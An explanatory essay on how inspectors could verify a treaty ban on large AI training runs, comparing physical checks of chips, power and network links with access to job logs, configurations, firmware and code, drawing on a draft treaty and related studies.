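# What inspectors of AI computing facilities should see: hardware only, or also workload records, configurations and firmware

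## What a facility contains and what a training ban asks inspectors to find out

An AI computing facility is a data centre whose main equipment is chips specialised for artificial intelligence, most often graphics processors (GPUs) such as Nvidia's H100. The same chips can do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training creates a model, or changes an existing one, by passing data through it and adjusting its internal numbers (the weights) many times. Inference runs an existing model to produce answers.

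Some researchers want states to ban large training runs by treaty while still letting facilities run inference, and a small literature on how to verify such a ban has appeared since 2023. Many of the proposals involve inspectors, but they differ in what the inspectors could see. With physical access only, inspectors see, count, seal and measure the chips, racks, cables and power systems from outside the machines. With records access, they also read data held by the machines or the operator, including job records, configurations, firmware and, at the extreme, code. The operator is whoever runs the facility, and in the hard case it acts for a state that wants to cheat undetected. A third option is for the operator to keep its records sealed, in a form that inspectors can test without reading. Judging between these options requires knowing what a facility contains.

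### Power, chips and cables

From outside a facility with 10,000 H100 chips, an inspector would see a large hall, cooling plant and a heavy electrical supply. In the simulation in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), one accelerator accounts for about 1,100 watts at peak, so 10,000 of them would draw about 11 megawatts. Sustained draw roughly indicates how hard the chips are working, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cautions that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation or financial modelling.

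A meter that takes several readings a second can detect the rhythm of training. When thousands of chips train one model, they all compute at once and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, and the power draw rises and falls accordingly. Inference has no such regular cycle, because the mix of user requests changes at every step. Kimpson and colleagues developed a way to find the training cycle from a meter on the facility's incoming supply, and two readings a second were enough. However, all their power traces were simulated, and the method would also flag other work with a similar regular cycle.

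The hall contains racks of servers. Eight GPUs to a server is common, which would make 1,250 servers in this example. Inspectors can count the chips, read their serial numbers, compare both with a declared list and attach seals, much as arms inspectors do with missiles. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, add a check for signs of tampering with the chips. An accurate count sets an upper limit on how much computation the facility can do. This limit is measured in chip-hours, where a chip-hour is one chip available for one hour, and the example facility has 240,000 of them every day. An inspector cannot learn from the count what the operator did with them.

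Cabling matters because chips that train a model together must exchange a lot of data. At each step they compute corrections to the model's weights, called gradients, and must combine them before the next step. The text answers a model produces are tiny by comparison. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore suggests wiring chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and outside links that can carry answers but are too slow for gradients. Inspectors could check this layout by looking at it. Fast cabling throughout the hall would show only that large training is possible.

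### Firmware, settings and logs

An inspector can examine all of that with the machines closed. The layers further in consist of data.

Firmware is low-level software in the chips, network cards and server controllers that governs how they start, run and report. Drivers, one level up, let the operating system communicate with the chip. The chip maker typically writes both, so an inspector could in principle compare the installed version with the maker's original. A match would help the inspector judge whether to believe the chips' own reports, but it would not show what the chips had been computing. Firmware can also detect particular uses. Wasil and colleagues point to Nvidia graphics cards whose firmware and drivers could recognise Ethereum mining, and they name modified firmware as one way to evade any similar mechanism for AI.

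Cluster configuration means the settings that determine which chips can communicate, how fast they can do so, and how the cluster is divided into groups. A facility that only serves models would probably have many separate groups, each big enough to run one or a few copies of a model. The operator would need to explain a single group spanning thousands of chips.

Job scheduler records come closer to a direct answer. The scheduler is the software that assigns workloads to chips. A workload is a single piece of work, such as a training run or a service answering users. The scheduler's logs list who ran each workload, on how many chips, and for how long, so they record the size and duration of any big training run that went through the scheduler. Where a facility rents out its chips, billing records hold some of the same information. But the operator keeps the logs and may be able to alter them,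 or to start work without using the scheduler. Wasil and colleagues list doctored logs among the standard ways to defeat a data centre inspection.

Telemetry is the readings that machines report about themselves. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) lists power, temperature, clock speed and the flow of data to and from the host computer among the readings that Nvidia's chips report, with updates tens of times a second. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* distinguishes readings for a whole cluster (power, network bandwidth) from readings for a single server (how busy the chip's cores and memory are). It cites classifiers that used both kinds of reading to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. The data came from jobs on an MIT supercomputer, so the classifiers were not tested on users trying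 to evade a treaty.

The innermost layer is the code, the data and the model weights. Gargiulo and Kulp divide a training step into three phases: a forward pass, in which the model processes its input; a backward pass, which computes the corrections; and an update, which applies them. Inference has only the forward pass, so an inspector who read the code, and knew for certain that it was the code that ran, could recognise training almost at once. Companies also guard this material most closely. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts model weights, algorithms, and training and user data among the industry's highly sensitive information.

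### Where physical access ends

Some equipment falls on both sides of the line between physical access and records access.

An inspector can see the cables in a facility but often can't see how the network is divided. An administrator can split one physical network into several, or rejoin them, by changing switch settings without touching a cable. Tracing the wiring therefore shows an inspector the largest network the operator could form, but the network that existed on a given day depended on the settings. Settings can't make a slow cable faster, so Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could enforce their bandwidth limits with physical access and monitoring, without access to code.

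Power readings are similarly ambiguous, because an inspector can either clamp a current probe around the cable that feeds a chip or read the power figure that the chip reports. Using the probe is physical access. It is a form of off-chip sensing, which means measuring current, heat or traffic with instruments the inspectors control. In Kimpson's (2026) *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, the verifier owns the probe, and the operator controls the software on the chip but cannot touch the probe. The chip's own figure is telemetry, even though it describes much the same current. Software under the operator's control reads it out, and Gargiulo and Kulp warn that such software could make up the figure or replay an old reading from a permitted workload while a hidden workload runs.

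Telemetry measures several quantities slowly, while a probe measures one quantity at up to millions of readings a second. But fitting a probe requires access to the chip's power cable. Kimpson and colleagues expect that real agreements will rarely allow this, and that meters will instead be installed at the rack or the facility's power supply, taking perhaps ten readings a second.

Even a measurement with the inspectors' own probe can depend on the operator. In Kimpson's method, the operator first declares what work the chip does. The inspectors then record sensor readings while that permitted work runs, and later look for departures from this reference recording. If the declaration is incomplete, or the operator runs something else during the recording, the comparison is less reliable.

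Network taps are harder to classify. Baker and colleagues describe devices, vetted by both sides, that would intercept the data passing between chips. A tap that only measures the volume of traffic is a form of off-chip sensing, but one that copies the contents captures the workload's own data. For the operator, that is hardly different from opening its records, whoever owns the tap.

### The rule and the 10,000-chip example

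In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that argues for an international halt to superintelligence development, published a draft treaty that includes a training ban. The draft appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who call the treaty's numbers best guesses that need further study.

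The draft measures a training run by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it uses, where each is one arithmetic operation on a chip. "Training run" covers any process that optimises a model's weights, including fine-tuning after the first, general training. The draft counts either the actual total or the equivalent in standard 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. This prevents an operator from claiming that operations on less precise numbers, which chips perform faster, should count for less.

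Training above 10^24 FLOP is prohibited. This limit is slightly below the scale of strong models from 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need advance approval and may be monitored. Further training of existing models has a lower cap of 10^23 FLOP, because the weights of many of these models are available for anyone to download and no treaty could recall them.

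Under a separate hardware threshold, states must declare every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents (one H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100 chip). Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers add up to more than 25 gigabits a second, or if the operator has networked them to run workloads together. For each cluster, the state files a register of the chips' location, type, number, serial numbers and interconnects, and renews it at least every 90 days.

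Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips partly because so few would be slow. They calculate that 16 H100s need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. At the same rate per chip, a facility with 10,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in roughly 28 hours. The 7.3-day run uses about 2,800 chip-hours, so a run a hundred times larger uses about 280,000. The 28-hour figure is extrapolated from the draft's 7.3 days and is not an estimate that Scher and colleagues make.

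| Size of run | Rule in the draft | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 10,000 H100s (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Approval and monitoring above this size | 7.3 days | 17 minutes |
| 10^23 FLOP | Ban on larger runs that further train an existing model | 73 days (arithmetic) | 2.8 hours |
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban on all larger runs | 2 years | 28 hours |

The 28-hour estimate rests on assumptions that Scher and colleagues call "realistic but optimistic": 8-bit numbers and half of the chips' theoretical speed. It also depends on 10,000 chips working together as efficiently as 16. If they were half as efficient, the run would still take only 56 hours. At the original efficiency, an operator using just 500 of the hall's chips, a twentieth of the total, would finish in a little over three weeks.

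Suppose the state has declared this facility and says it does only inference, which the draft allows on existing models. Inspectors arrive and find exactly 10,000 chips, with every serial number matching the register and every seal intact. They would find the same thing whether the operator was honest or had finished a prohibited training run the day before, so a correct chip count does not settle whether the state has complied.

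### Hidden facilities and hidden work

A state that wants to break the ban can build a facility it never declares or misuse one that it has declared. Baker and colleagues separate two goals of verification, accounting for the use of known data centres and establishing that there are no hidden ones. Wasil and colleagues similarly distinguish unauthorised data centres from unauthorised training runs.

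The search for hidden facilities relies mostly on satellites, customs data, chip supply chains and informants. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. If they are right, a secret copy of the example facility would be risky to build, and a state planning a large training run has some reason to hide it among the legitimate work of a known facility.

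The disagreement over records concerns that second kind of cheating. Reading a declared facility's logs will seldom help inspectors find an undeclared one. Inside the declared facility, though, inspectors face what Baker and colleagues call a "large leap" from knowing where a data centre is to knowing how its operator uses it. One way to make that leap is compute accounting, which means showing that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a prohibited run.

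The separation is imperfect. Baker and colleagues concede that a cheater could combine unexplained chip-hours in declared facilities with undeclared capacity elsewhere, each too small to stand out. Scher and Thiergart worry that several sites of around 5,000 chips might together carry out a training run that none could complete alone in the time available, and conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

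In 2024, Wasil and colleagues doubted that a visit to a declared site could expose hidden training. They thought this would probably require chips that log their own activity. Gargiulo and Kulp later clamped a probe around the power cable of a single GPU to test whether they could recognise training without logs.

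## The case for limiting inspectors to the physical hardware

The best argument for giving inspectors only physical access is that if they limit what the hardware can do, they may not need to know what it is computing, which Gargiulo and Kulp tried to determine with their probe. If every chip in a facility is off, or if the chips run but cannot exchange data fast enough to train a large model together, it matters much less what software the operator has installed.

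Hardware-only inspection needs little new technology. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that states with enough political will could begin physical inspections at once, while secure reporting mechanisms inside the chips were at least two years away. Inspectors would also see no code. Scher and Thiergart expect that, in some futures where states want an AI treaty, AI code will be among a government's most sensitive secrets, comparable to the location of its nuclear weapons. Inspectors would also have to take little on trust, because they can count the chips that the operator declares.

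Physical inspection also has a long precedent. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals in place, according to figures that Scher and colleagues quote. They add that the START I treaty of 1991, which limited American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years.

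Neither source would limit inspectors to the hardware. Scher and Thiergart also consider giving inspectors temporary access to code, and under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, operators would declare their workloads and inspectors could have some of them rerun. Physical measures are common in such proposals, however. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that seven included on-site inspectors, five included tamper-proof cameras, and five included limits on the data rate between chips.

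### Counting, sealing and watching the chips

A chip count is only useful if inspectors can reconcile it with the previous one. The draft treaty therefore requires 14 days' notice before chips move and allows inspectors to watch the transfer. Broken chips count as working chips until the treaty's technical body certifies their destruction. Without that rule, an operator could report 500 chips as scrap and install them somewhere else.

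Inspectors do not need to examine every chip. Scher and Thiergart suggest checking a random sample. Suppose the operator of the 10,000-chip facility has moved 500 chips to a secret site and put dummies in their place. Each chip drawn has a 5% chance of being a dummy, so a sample of 60 would include at least one dummy about 95% of the time. If only 100 chips were missing, inspectors would need to examine about 300 to have the same chance of finding one.

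This assumes that inspectors can recognise a dummy. Scher and Thiergart warn that ordinary serial numbers would not stop a determined cheat, who could copy a number onto another part. A stronger identity check would use a secret cryptographic key inside each chip, or tiny manufacturing differences that are very hard to reproduce. Many AI chips already have some version of this, but Scher and Thiergart don't know whether it would hold up against a state that owns the chips and can take them apart.

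Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. Many data centres already have cameras, but Scher and Thiergart expect inspectors would more likely install their own and point them at the chips. The cameras would show whether anyone added, removed or modified a chip, or changed the cables. All of this establishes that the declared chips are still in the building, but it doesn't show inspectors what the chips are running, if anything.

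### Checking that chips are off

That gap disappears if the chips have no power. The example facility's load should then fall from about 11 megawatts to what the lighting and building equipment use. If the operator secretly ran just 500 of the chips, the load would rise by about 550 kilowatts, which a meter on the incoming cable should easily show. Inspectors could also seal the circuit breakers.

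An operator could try to bypass the power meter with a hidden second power supply, or by moving chips elsewhere, so inspectors would need to combine the meter with cameras and repeated chip counts. They would not need the operator's logs, since a chip without power cannot train anything.

Koopmanschap and Barten treat complete shutdown as the reliable last resort when other monitoring leaves doubt. They point out that once chips are concentrated in known facilities, the operator can cut the power to all of them from a single point. They assess only technical feasibility and leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which could be large because the chips may be running services that people depend on. Scher and Thiergart consider shutdown suitable for emergencies or transitional periods and look for ways to let permitted work continue.

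### Slowing the links between groups of chips

The main physical method proposed for preventing large training runs while still allowing inference is to limit the data rate between groups of chips. Large training runs usually spread copies of a model over many groups, each working on different data, and the groups have to average their corrections to the weights before every step. Inference only passes text in and out, so the limit affects it much less.

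Scher and Thiergart calculate the bandwidth needed for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, running on groups of 128 H100s. At 16 bits per weight, one full set of corrections takes up about 810 gigabytes (GB). Each group must send and receive that much every 6.2 seconds, which requires 131 GB per second in each direction.

For inference, they estimate that the same group could read about 40,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. A token needs at most 17 bits, so the incoming text amounts to 85 kilobytes (KB) per second. Writing answers is slower and needs about 17 KB per second. Ordinary training therefore needs roughly 1.5 million times as much capacity as text inference, and a limit set anywhere between the two would block training but allow inference.

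For example, a model with 100 billion weights produces 200 GB of corrections at each exchange. Over a link that carries 10 megabytes (MB) per second, one exchange would take 20,000 seconds, or about 5.6 hours, but ordinary training needs one every few seconds. The same link could carry more than a hundred times a group's text traffic.

Scher and Thiergart suggest a much lower limit of 125 KB per second (one megabit per second) in each direction. They aim to make large training runs about 100 times slower, even for an operator who uses methods designed for slow links.

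| Traffic in or out of a group of 128 H100s | Data rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training of a 405-billion-weight model | 131 GB per second |
| The same training with methods designed for slow links | 13.1 MB per second |
| Suggested limit | 125 KB per second |
| Text inference, incoming | 85 KB per second |
| Text inference, outgoing | 17 KB per second |

With a limit this tight, loading the full Llama model into a group's memory would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose network equipment with a physical switch between fast and slow settings. Inspectors would allow the fast setting occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. At 400 gigabits per second, a typical fast rate, the model would load in about 16 seconds. An operator could also use the fast period to exchange training corrections. But at 6.2 seconds a step, almost 28,000 training steps would pass between fast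 periods, far more than the few hundred in the experiments that Scher and Thiergart cite.

Inspectors would check the position of the switch on random visits and by camera. They would also need to know that the approved slow equipment contained no hidden fast channel, so Scher and Thiergart want its supply chain monitored as well. A concealed radio could defeat the arrangement, since a 5G phone can reach around 500 megabits per second. Scher and Thiergart suggest putting each group in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals.

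### Training methods that communicate rarely

The most common technical objection is that training can work with much less communication than it normally uses. One method, DiLoCo, reduces communication by exchanging corrections less often. Each group trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then shares only the accumulated change. Scher and Thiergart cite an experiment in which a model with 150 million weights performed about as well as with ordinary training, even though groups exchanged data only once every 500 steps. With 1.1 billion weights, another team found slightly worse results when groups exchanged data every 125 steps and a larger drop in performance at every 500.

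The other way is to compress the corrections. Scher and Thiergart cite a method that shrank them 117-fold without harming the result, although that experiment fine-tuned an existing model. They assume an operator could combine a hundredfold reduction from each technique, which lowers the required rate 10,000-fold, to the 13.1 MB per second in the table. They call this adjustment rough and a large source of error.

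With those savings, the 10 MB per second link in the example above would no longer be an obstacle. The 200 GB exchange would shrink to 2 GB and take 200 seconds. If each training step still took 6.2 seconds, the groups would need an exchange only every 620 seconds, so the transfer could finish while the chips worked on the next steps. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes an even looser proposal, originally from a request for comment by the US Bureau of Industry and Security, to cap traffic between groups at 1 GB per second. That is about 76 times what Scher and Thiergart's low-communication run would need.

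The suggested limit of 125 KB per second would work better, stretching the 2 GB exchange to about 4.4 hours and making the run about 26 times slower. The slowdown is less than 100-fold because this model is a quarter of the size of Llama 3.1 405B, so there are fewer corrections to send. Smaller models matter because the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP is fairly low. Scher and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model with about 120 billion weights, used about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times the limit.

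Distributed training has advanced since 2024. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion weights from scratch, across continents and at ordinary internet speeds. In one project, INTELLECT-1, the machines synchronised only once every 38 minutes. In that time, a link at Scher and Thiergart's limit would carry 285 MB. A full set of corrections for a 10-billion-weight model is 20 GB, about 70 times too large to send uncompressed. Hundredfold compression would reduce it to 200 MB, which would fit. It is uncertain whether compression that strong would work as well in training from scratch as it did in fine-tuning, but the limit already leaves little margin of safety for a model of this size. An operator can also make a small model's training run as large as it likes by using more data.

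The survey that reports these results is pessimistic about rate limits. It quotes another group's view that their long-term usefulness is "increasingly questionable", though it also says it is unclear whether low-communication training can keep up with the best models. Scher and Thiergart think better methods are unlikely to close the gap between training and text inference. They could also tighten the limit somewhat, because they expect that operators could compress text to less than one bit per token, which would reduce a group's incoming text to less than 5 KB per second. The draft treaty would also restrict research into distributed training that would make it easier to evade the rules, but this would not address methods already published.

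An operator could also give each group a few of the model's layers, rather than a copy of the whole model, and pass intermediate results from group to group. Scher and Thiergart consider an operator who claims to run inference on 128 separate groups but secretly trains one very deep model across all of them. Even if the model were designed to keep the intermediate results small, the slow links would let through only 12.5 tokens a second. Hundredfold compression would raise this to 1,250 tokens a second, still about 2,000 times slower than Llama's training. Rate limits therefore seem more robust against this method than against infrequent exchanges of corrections.

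### What a slow link still lets through

Some prohibited training would need no link between groups. At the draft treaty's rate, 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a group of 128 would take about three months. The same group would reach the 10^23 FLOP cap on further training of existing models in about nine days. The example facility would contain 78 such groups, and each could train a separate model.

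This also caps the slowdown that rate limits can cause in that facility at about 78-fold. All 10,000 chips working together would need about 28 hours to reach the treaty's limit. A single group would need about 78 times as long, and the operator can always use a single group, however slow the links between groups are. Scher and Thiergart published their calculation a year before the draft treaty appeared, and they chose groups of 128 chips because that size suits efficient inference.

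Smaller groups would help, because a group of 16 chips working alone would need two years. Sixteen H100s could still run the Llama model, since their combined 1,280 GB of memory is enough to hold it at 16 bits per weight. But Scher and Thiergart expect significant efficiency gains from larger groups, and a state that depends on inference would have to give those up.

Rate limits also hinder permitted work that moves more data than text does. A single high-definition video stream typically needs several megabits per second, so a group limited to one megabit per second could not deliver even one in real time. Scher and Thiergart concede that the limits might rule out generating images, audio or video, and they are unsure how to solve this. They suggest that most groups could handle only text, while a few with faster links accept closer oversight. Limiting only the data that leaves a group would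 let the model accept images and video but reply in text. Training across groups would still be slow because each group must send out its corrections.

Changes in how companies develop AI could weaken the method further. Scher and Thiergart describe a possible future in which most of the computation behind a new model goes into generating training text with existing models. This is inference, and the text would pass easily through the slow links. Updating the weights might then take only a small part of the total computation, perhaps small enough for a few groups to handle.

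### Readiness and staffing

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reviews 20 mechanisms and gives physical inspection its highest readiness rating, "currently deployable". No other verification method in the review receives that rating. Limits on data rates enforced by external network equipment are rated one step lower, as "near-term", which means they need engineering work but no fundamental research. Limits built into the chips are rated "speculative". The ratings are one author's judgments from the literature, not those of an expert panel.

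The survey also notes that inspections are labour-intensive and cannot monitor a facility continuously. It cites an auditing framework whose highest level combines short-notice visits, destructive testing of sample hardware and continuous monitoring designed to catch active deception. According to the framework, this level is not yet feasible. A treaty between rivals would probably need something close to it.

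Nuclear plant staffing gives a rough idea of how many inspectors would be needed. Scher and colleagues note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two resident inspectors at each commercial plant. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide with a capacity above 10 megawatts, the scale of the example facility. Two residents at each would mean 1,000 inspectors. Keeping one inspector on duty at every site around the clock would take more than 2,000, since a week has 168 hours and most people work about 40. Many of those data centres hold no AI chips, which would lower the figure, but the draft treaty covers clusters of just over 16 H100-equivalents, so it would reach many smaller sites. For this reason, the draft lets the treaty's technical body require states to move their chips into fewer facilities.

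Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement costs to rise if states have to lower the threshold, because more actors could then break the rules. They think that control of known facilities would remain workable, and that the search for hidden sites would fail first.

### Off, or running under supervision

Whether hardware access is enough depends on what the treaty allows. It might well be enough under a treaty that required all large clusters to shut down, because inspectors would only need to find the chips, count them and confirm that they had no power. The draft by Scher and colleagues instead allows inference on existing models, so inspectors would have to distinguish that inference from other work.

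As a fallback, the draft requires chips to be powered off if its technical body decides that the available methods cannot give sufficient assurance about how the chips are being used. Inspectors or other approved means must then continually verify that the chips stay off. Scher and colleagues think current chips are too insecure for remote monitoring. Until that changes, they expect a choice between continuous on-site monitoring and switching the chips off.

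The rule may be harder to apply to the United States and China, the states that matter most. Under the draft, they would form the treaty's initial Executive Council, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. Read literally, the draft would let either country block an order to power down its own facilities.

Powering down the chips is also reversible. A state that expelled the inspectors could switch the chips back on and restore the fast links by changing the network equipment. The example facility could then finish a prohibited run in a little over a day. Cameras and seals would reveal the breach, but other states would have very little time to respond. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this breakout time may be too short if the chips are not destroyed, and they rely on strong verification and the political will to enforce the treaty.

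Even so, the power-down rule lets inspections start with physical access alone, because the operator no longer benefits from uncertainty. If counts, meters and slow links leave too much doubt, the state loses the use of its chips. This gives it a reason to offer more evidence, and the facility's own job records are an obvious place to start.

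## The case for opening job records, configurations and firmware

A training ban restricts what chips may do, and the machines and their operator hold the most direct evidence of what the chips did. Baker and colleagues think most rules on AI raise much the same problem of identifying the models, data and code that an operator used. Inspectors can also use records to check past activity. A prohibited run does not change the chip count or break the seals, but it would probably show in the job log, the network settings and the storage system, unless the operator had altered them.

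Opening records could also spare a facility some of the physical restrictions, such as slow network links, which may rule out video, or a power-down, which stops all work. An operator who can show what the chips are doing has a better argument for keeping them running on a fast network.

### What a prohibited run would leave behind

A scheduler entry's chip count multiplied by the job's duration gives its chip-hours, which limit how much training the job could have done. At the chip speed the draft treaty assumes, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 280,000 chip-hours, which could appear in the log as 10,000 chips for 28 hours or 500 chips for 23 days. Even at the chips' full theoretical speed, twice what the treaty assumes, the run would need 140,000 chip-hours, so no single entry below that figure could be a complete run of that size.

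Restarts are another clue that a job is training. In an ordinary large training run the chips work in step, so one failed chip can stop thousands of others until the operator restarts the job. Chips that serve separate copies of a model don't depend on each other this way. If 5,000 chips repeatedly stopped and started together, the operator would struggle to explain the job as inference. A 28-hour run might finish before many chips fail, so this clue is more useful for long runs.

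An operator can also stop a run and resume it later under another name. A run of 280,000 chip-hours could then appear in the job records as 280 entries of 1,000 chip-hours each, none large enough to stand out. To link these entries, inspectors would need to know which files each job read and wrote.

Storage logs can supply that. During training, operators regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the model's current weights to resume from after a failure. For a model with 100 billion weights, each checkpoint takes up 200 GB at 16 bits per weight, so hourly checkpoints over 28 hours would total 5.6 terabytes (TB). The checkpoints would also link the 280 small jobs, because each job would begin by loading the checkpoint that the previous one saved. An inference facility reads files of this size when it loads a model, but has little reason to keep writing new ones. An operator training a model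 could skip the checkpoints and risk losing work, but would still have to save the finished model to use it.

Training text leaves traces too. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so a run of 10^24 FLOP would train this model on about 1.7 trillion tokens. At 17 bits per token, that is about 3.5 TB of text, or less if the operator repeats some of it. The chips would read this text from storage, whereas a service answering users receives most of its text over the outside network.

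Network settings would show whether the chips could have worked together. Suppose the facility normally runs 78 groups of 128 chips. A history of changes might reveal that an administrator joined all the groups on Friday evening and separated them on Sunday. The current settings would look normal by Monday, so inspectors would need the history as well. They would also have to look for small changes, since joining four groups gives the operator 512 chips, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in 23 days. Training a model inside one group requires no change to the network, so the history wouldn't show it.

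Firmware reveals little about past jobs, but inspectors may need to read its versions and settings to check that restrictions are in force. The draft treaty would let its technical body limit the chips' speed, memory bandwidth or numerical precision, as well as the links between them. Wasil and colleagues suggest firmware that reports a violation when an operator connects too many chips or runs forbidden operations. Scher and colleagues point out that an owner could get round such measures by not installing the firmware update. Inspectors would be able to detect this by reading the installed version. They could also ask about a change of settings made shortly before a large job.

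Inspectors can use code to answer questions that the other records leave open. An inspector who opens a job labelled "inference" and finds instructions for updating the model's weights knows that the label is wrong. The inspector can also calculate the size of a training run from the code's settings. For 100 billion weights and 1.7 trillion tokens, the rule of thumb of 6 FLOP per weight per token gives about 10^24 FLOP. The inspector can do this before the run finishes, or even before it starts.

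Reading code can also explain a mismatch between declared work and time spent. Training software often repeats some operations to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run declared at 10^25 FLOP for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. An inspector with only the job log might see that the run took longer than its declared size required, but not whether the extra time concealed another job. The code would show how much repetition to expect.

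### A run divided among several sites

Suppose the state instead divides the run among four declared facilities, with 500 chips at each. Ignoring losses from slow connections, the 2,000 chips would need about six days, and each facility's log would show 70,000 chip-hours. Each job would be too small to be a complete run of 10^24 FLOP. But inspectors who compared the logs would see four jobs of equal size that started and stopped together. Network records would show the sites exchanging data at regular intervals, perhaps 200 GB at a time for the 100-billion-weight model, or 2 GB with hundredfold compression.

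To see this pattern, inspectors would have to combine the records of all four sites. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on how cloud companies could help regulate AI, recommends standard reports that regulators can add up across providers, so that developers cannot escape the rules by splitting their work among them. The paper mainly concerns domestic regulation, and a treaty would need the same arrangement to work between states and to cover facilities that have no outside customers.

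If one of the four sites were undeclared, inspectors would have no log for it, but they might still notice a declared site sending regular transfers to an address that matched no registered facility.

### What published proposals ask for

Wasil and colleagues propose a checklist for data centre inspections that covers both hardware and records. Inspectors would confirm that the chips are approved models and that their total computing power is within the agreed limit. They would also examine records and transcripts of large training runs, and check the chips' activity logs to confirm that the operator used the chips for their declared purposes and ran only licensed code. In separate inspections of AI developers, inspectors could review code and interview staff. To protect secrets, Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors might see enough to rule out an unauthorised training run without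 learning exactly what tasks the chips perform.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires the most detailed records for the training it permits. Under Article IV, a state that plans a training run above 10^22 FLOP must report it beforehand and provide all training code, all training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Staff of the treaty's technical body may study this material under supervision, on site or through an approved secure system, but inspectors may not remove data or storage devices. American and Chinese inspectors must both be at the facility and approve the run in writing before it starts. During the run, the technical body can request checkpoints, and it can order a pause if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities.

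The state in the example says that its facility does only inference, so it would have no training run to report and Article IV would not open its records. The duty to report would still make job records more useful, because any unreported training run above 10^22 FLOP is a breach. At the draft's rate, a run of that size takes only about 2,800 chip-hours. Inspectors who found an unreported run in the log would not have to prove that it had passed 10^24 FLOP.

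Article VII of the draft requires states to accept continuous on-site verification of chip use at every declared cluster, but leaves the choice of methods to the technical body. These methods "may include" inspectors, cameras, sensors, mechanisms built into chips, operators' declarations of their workloads, and reruns of those workloads. None of these is compulsory everywhere, and the article allows less intrusive methods at sensitive sites.

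A declaration also gives inspectors less information than a log, because the operator decides how to summarise the work. Article VII does not mention raw scheduler logs, network settings or firmware versions. Its list is open-ended, so the technical body could demand them, but it could also decide that cameras and slow links were enough. Opening all these records would therefore go further than the draft guarantees.

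### Access in place of new technology

Much of the argument for opening records is that inspectors could start using them soon. Scher and Thiergart write that one way to check that chips are not running a large training job is to read the code they are running. They acknowledge the privacy and security concerns, but reading code does not require the research that secure monitoring devices need. A state can therefore make up for immature technology by granting more access. Scher and Thiergart also estimate that operators could set up detailed registries of chip use in less than a year.

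In late 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress over the previous year towards chip mechanisms that could withstand a capable state, and expected development to take another two to five years. A treaty that began before the mechanisms were ready would have to rely on what inspectors could examine directly.

Code access may also stay effective for longer than limits on data rates, which new training methods could defeat. Scher and Thiergart expect inspectors with code access to remain useful if training methods change in this way, although the details of their work would differ.

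Inspectors also would not necessarily need to read code all the time. In one arrangement that Scher and Thiergart describe, inspectors read the code for the facility's most common permitted jobs while making reference recordings of power use and network traffic, then train a classifier on the recordings. They ask to see code again only if the readings drift or the operator changes its main workloads.

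The initial access matters because the facility's chips, software and models might differ from those used to train a classifier elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart think this method could be ready within two years, but they are unsure how stable the readings would be. They also warn that inspectors may find it hard to tell whether they have seen the real code.

### What cloud providers already record

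Much of the industry already keeps similar records. Cloud providers track how customers use their machines to bill them, manage capacity and check that they are delivering the promised service. *Governing Through the Cloud* rates record keeping as highly feasible. It concludes that providers could probably use data they already collect to tell whether a customer is training a large model or running one, and could estimate how many operations the work took. Scher and colleagues suggest that some states might build on this light-touch monitoring.

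These are judgments about feasibility, not test results, and they mostly concern commercial customers. A cloud company has a financial reason to record every chip-hour it can charge for. A state laboratory that runs its own facility may not bill its users, but it would still need a scheduler to divide the chips among them.

Some operators already report to governments as well. An EU directive required operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing capacity to report their energy performance for 2023. The example facility, at about 11 megawatts, would be far above that threshold. The required figures included incoming and outgoing traffic and the total amount of data stored and processed. But these are totals for a whole site, so inspectors could not use them to identify a job.

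A treaty would change how much the records contain, and foreign inspectors would see entries that now go to a provider's own billing and engineering staff. States would also have to agree on how long operators must keep the records. Providers now keep them for as long as regulations or business needs require, but a log that the operator deletes after 30 days would be of little use to inspectors who visit every 90 days.

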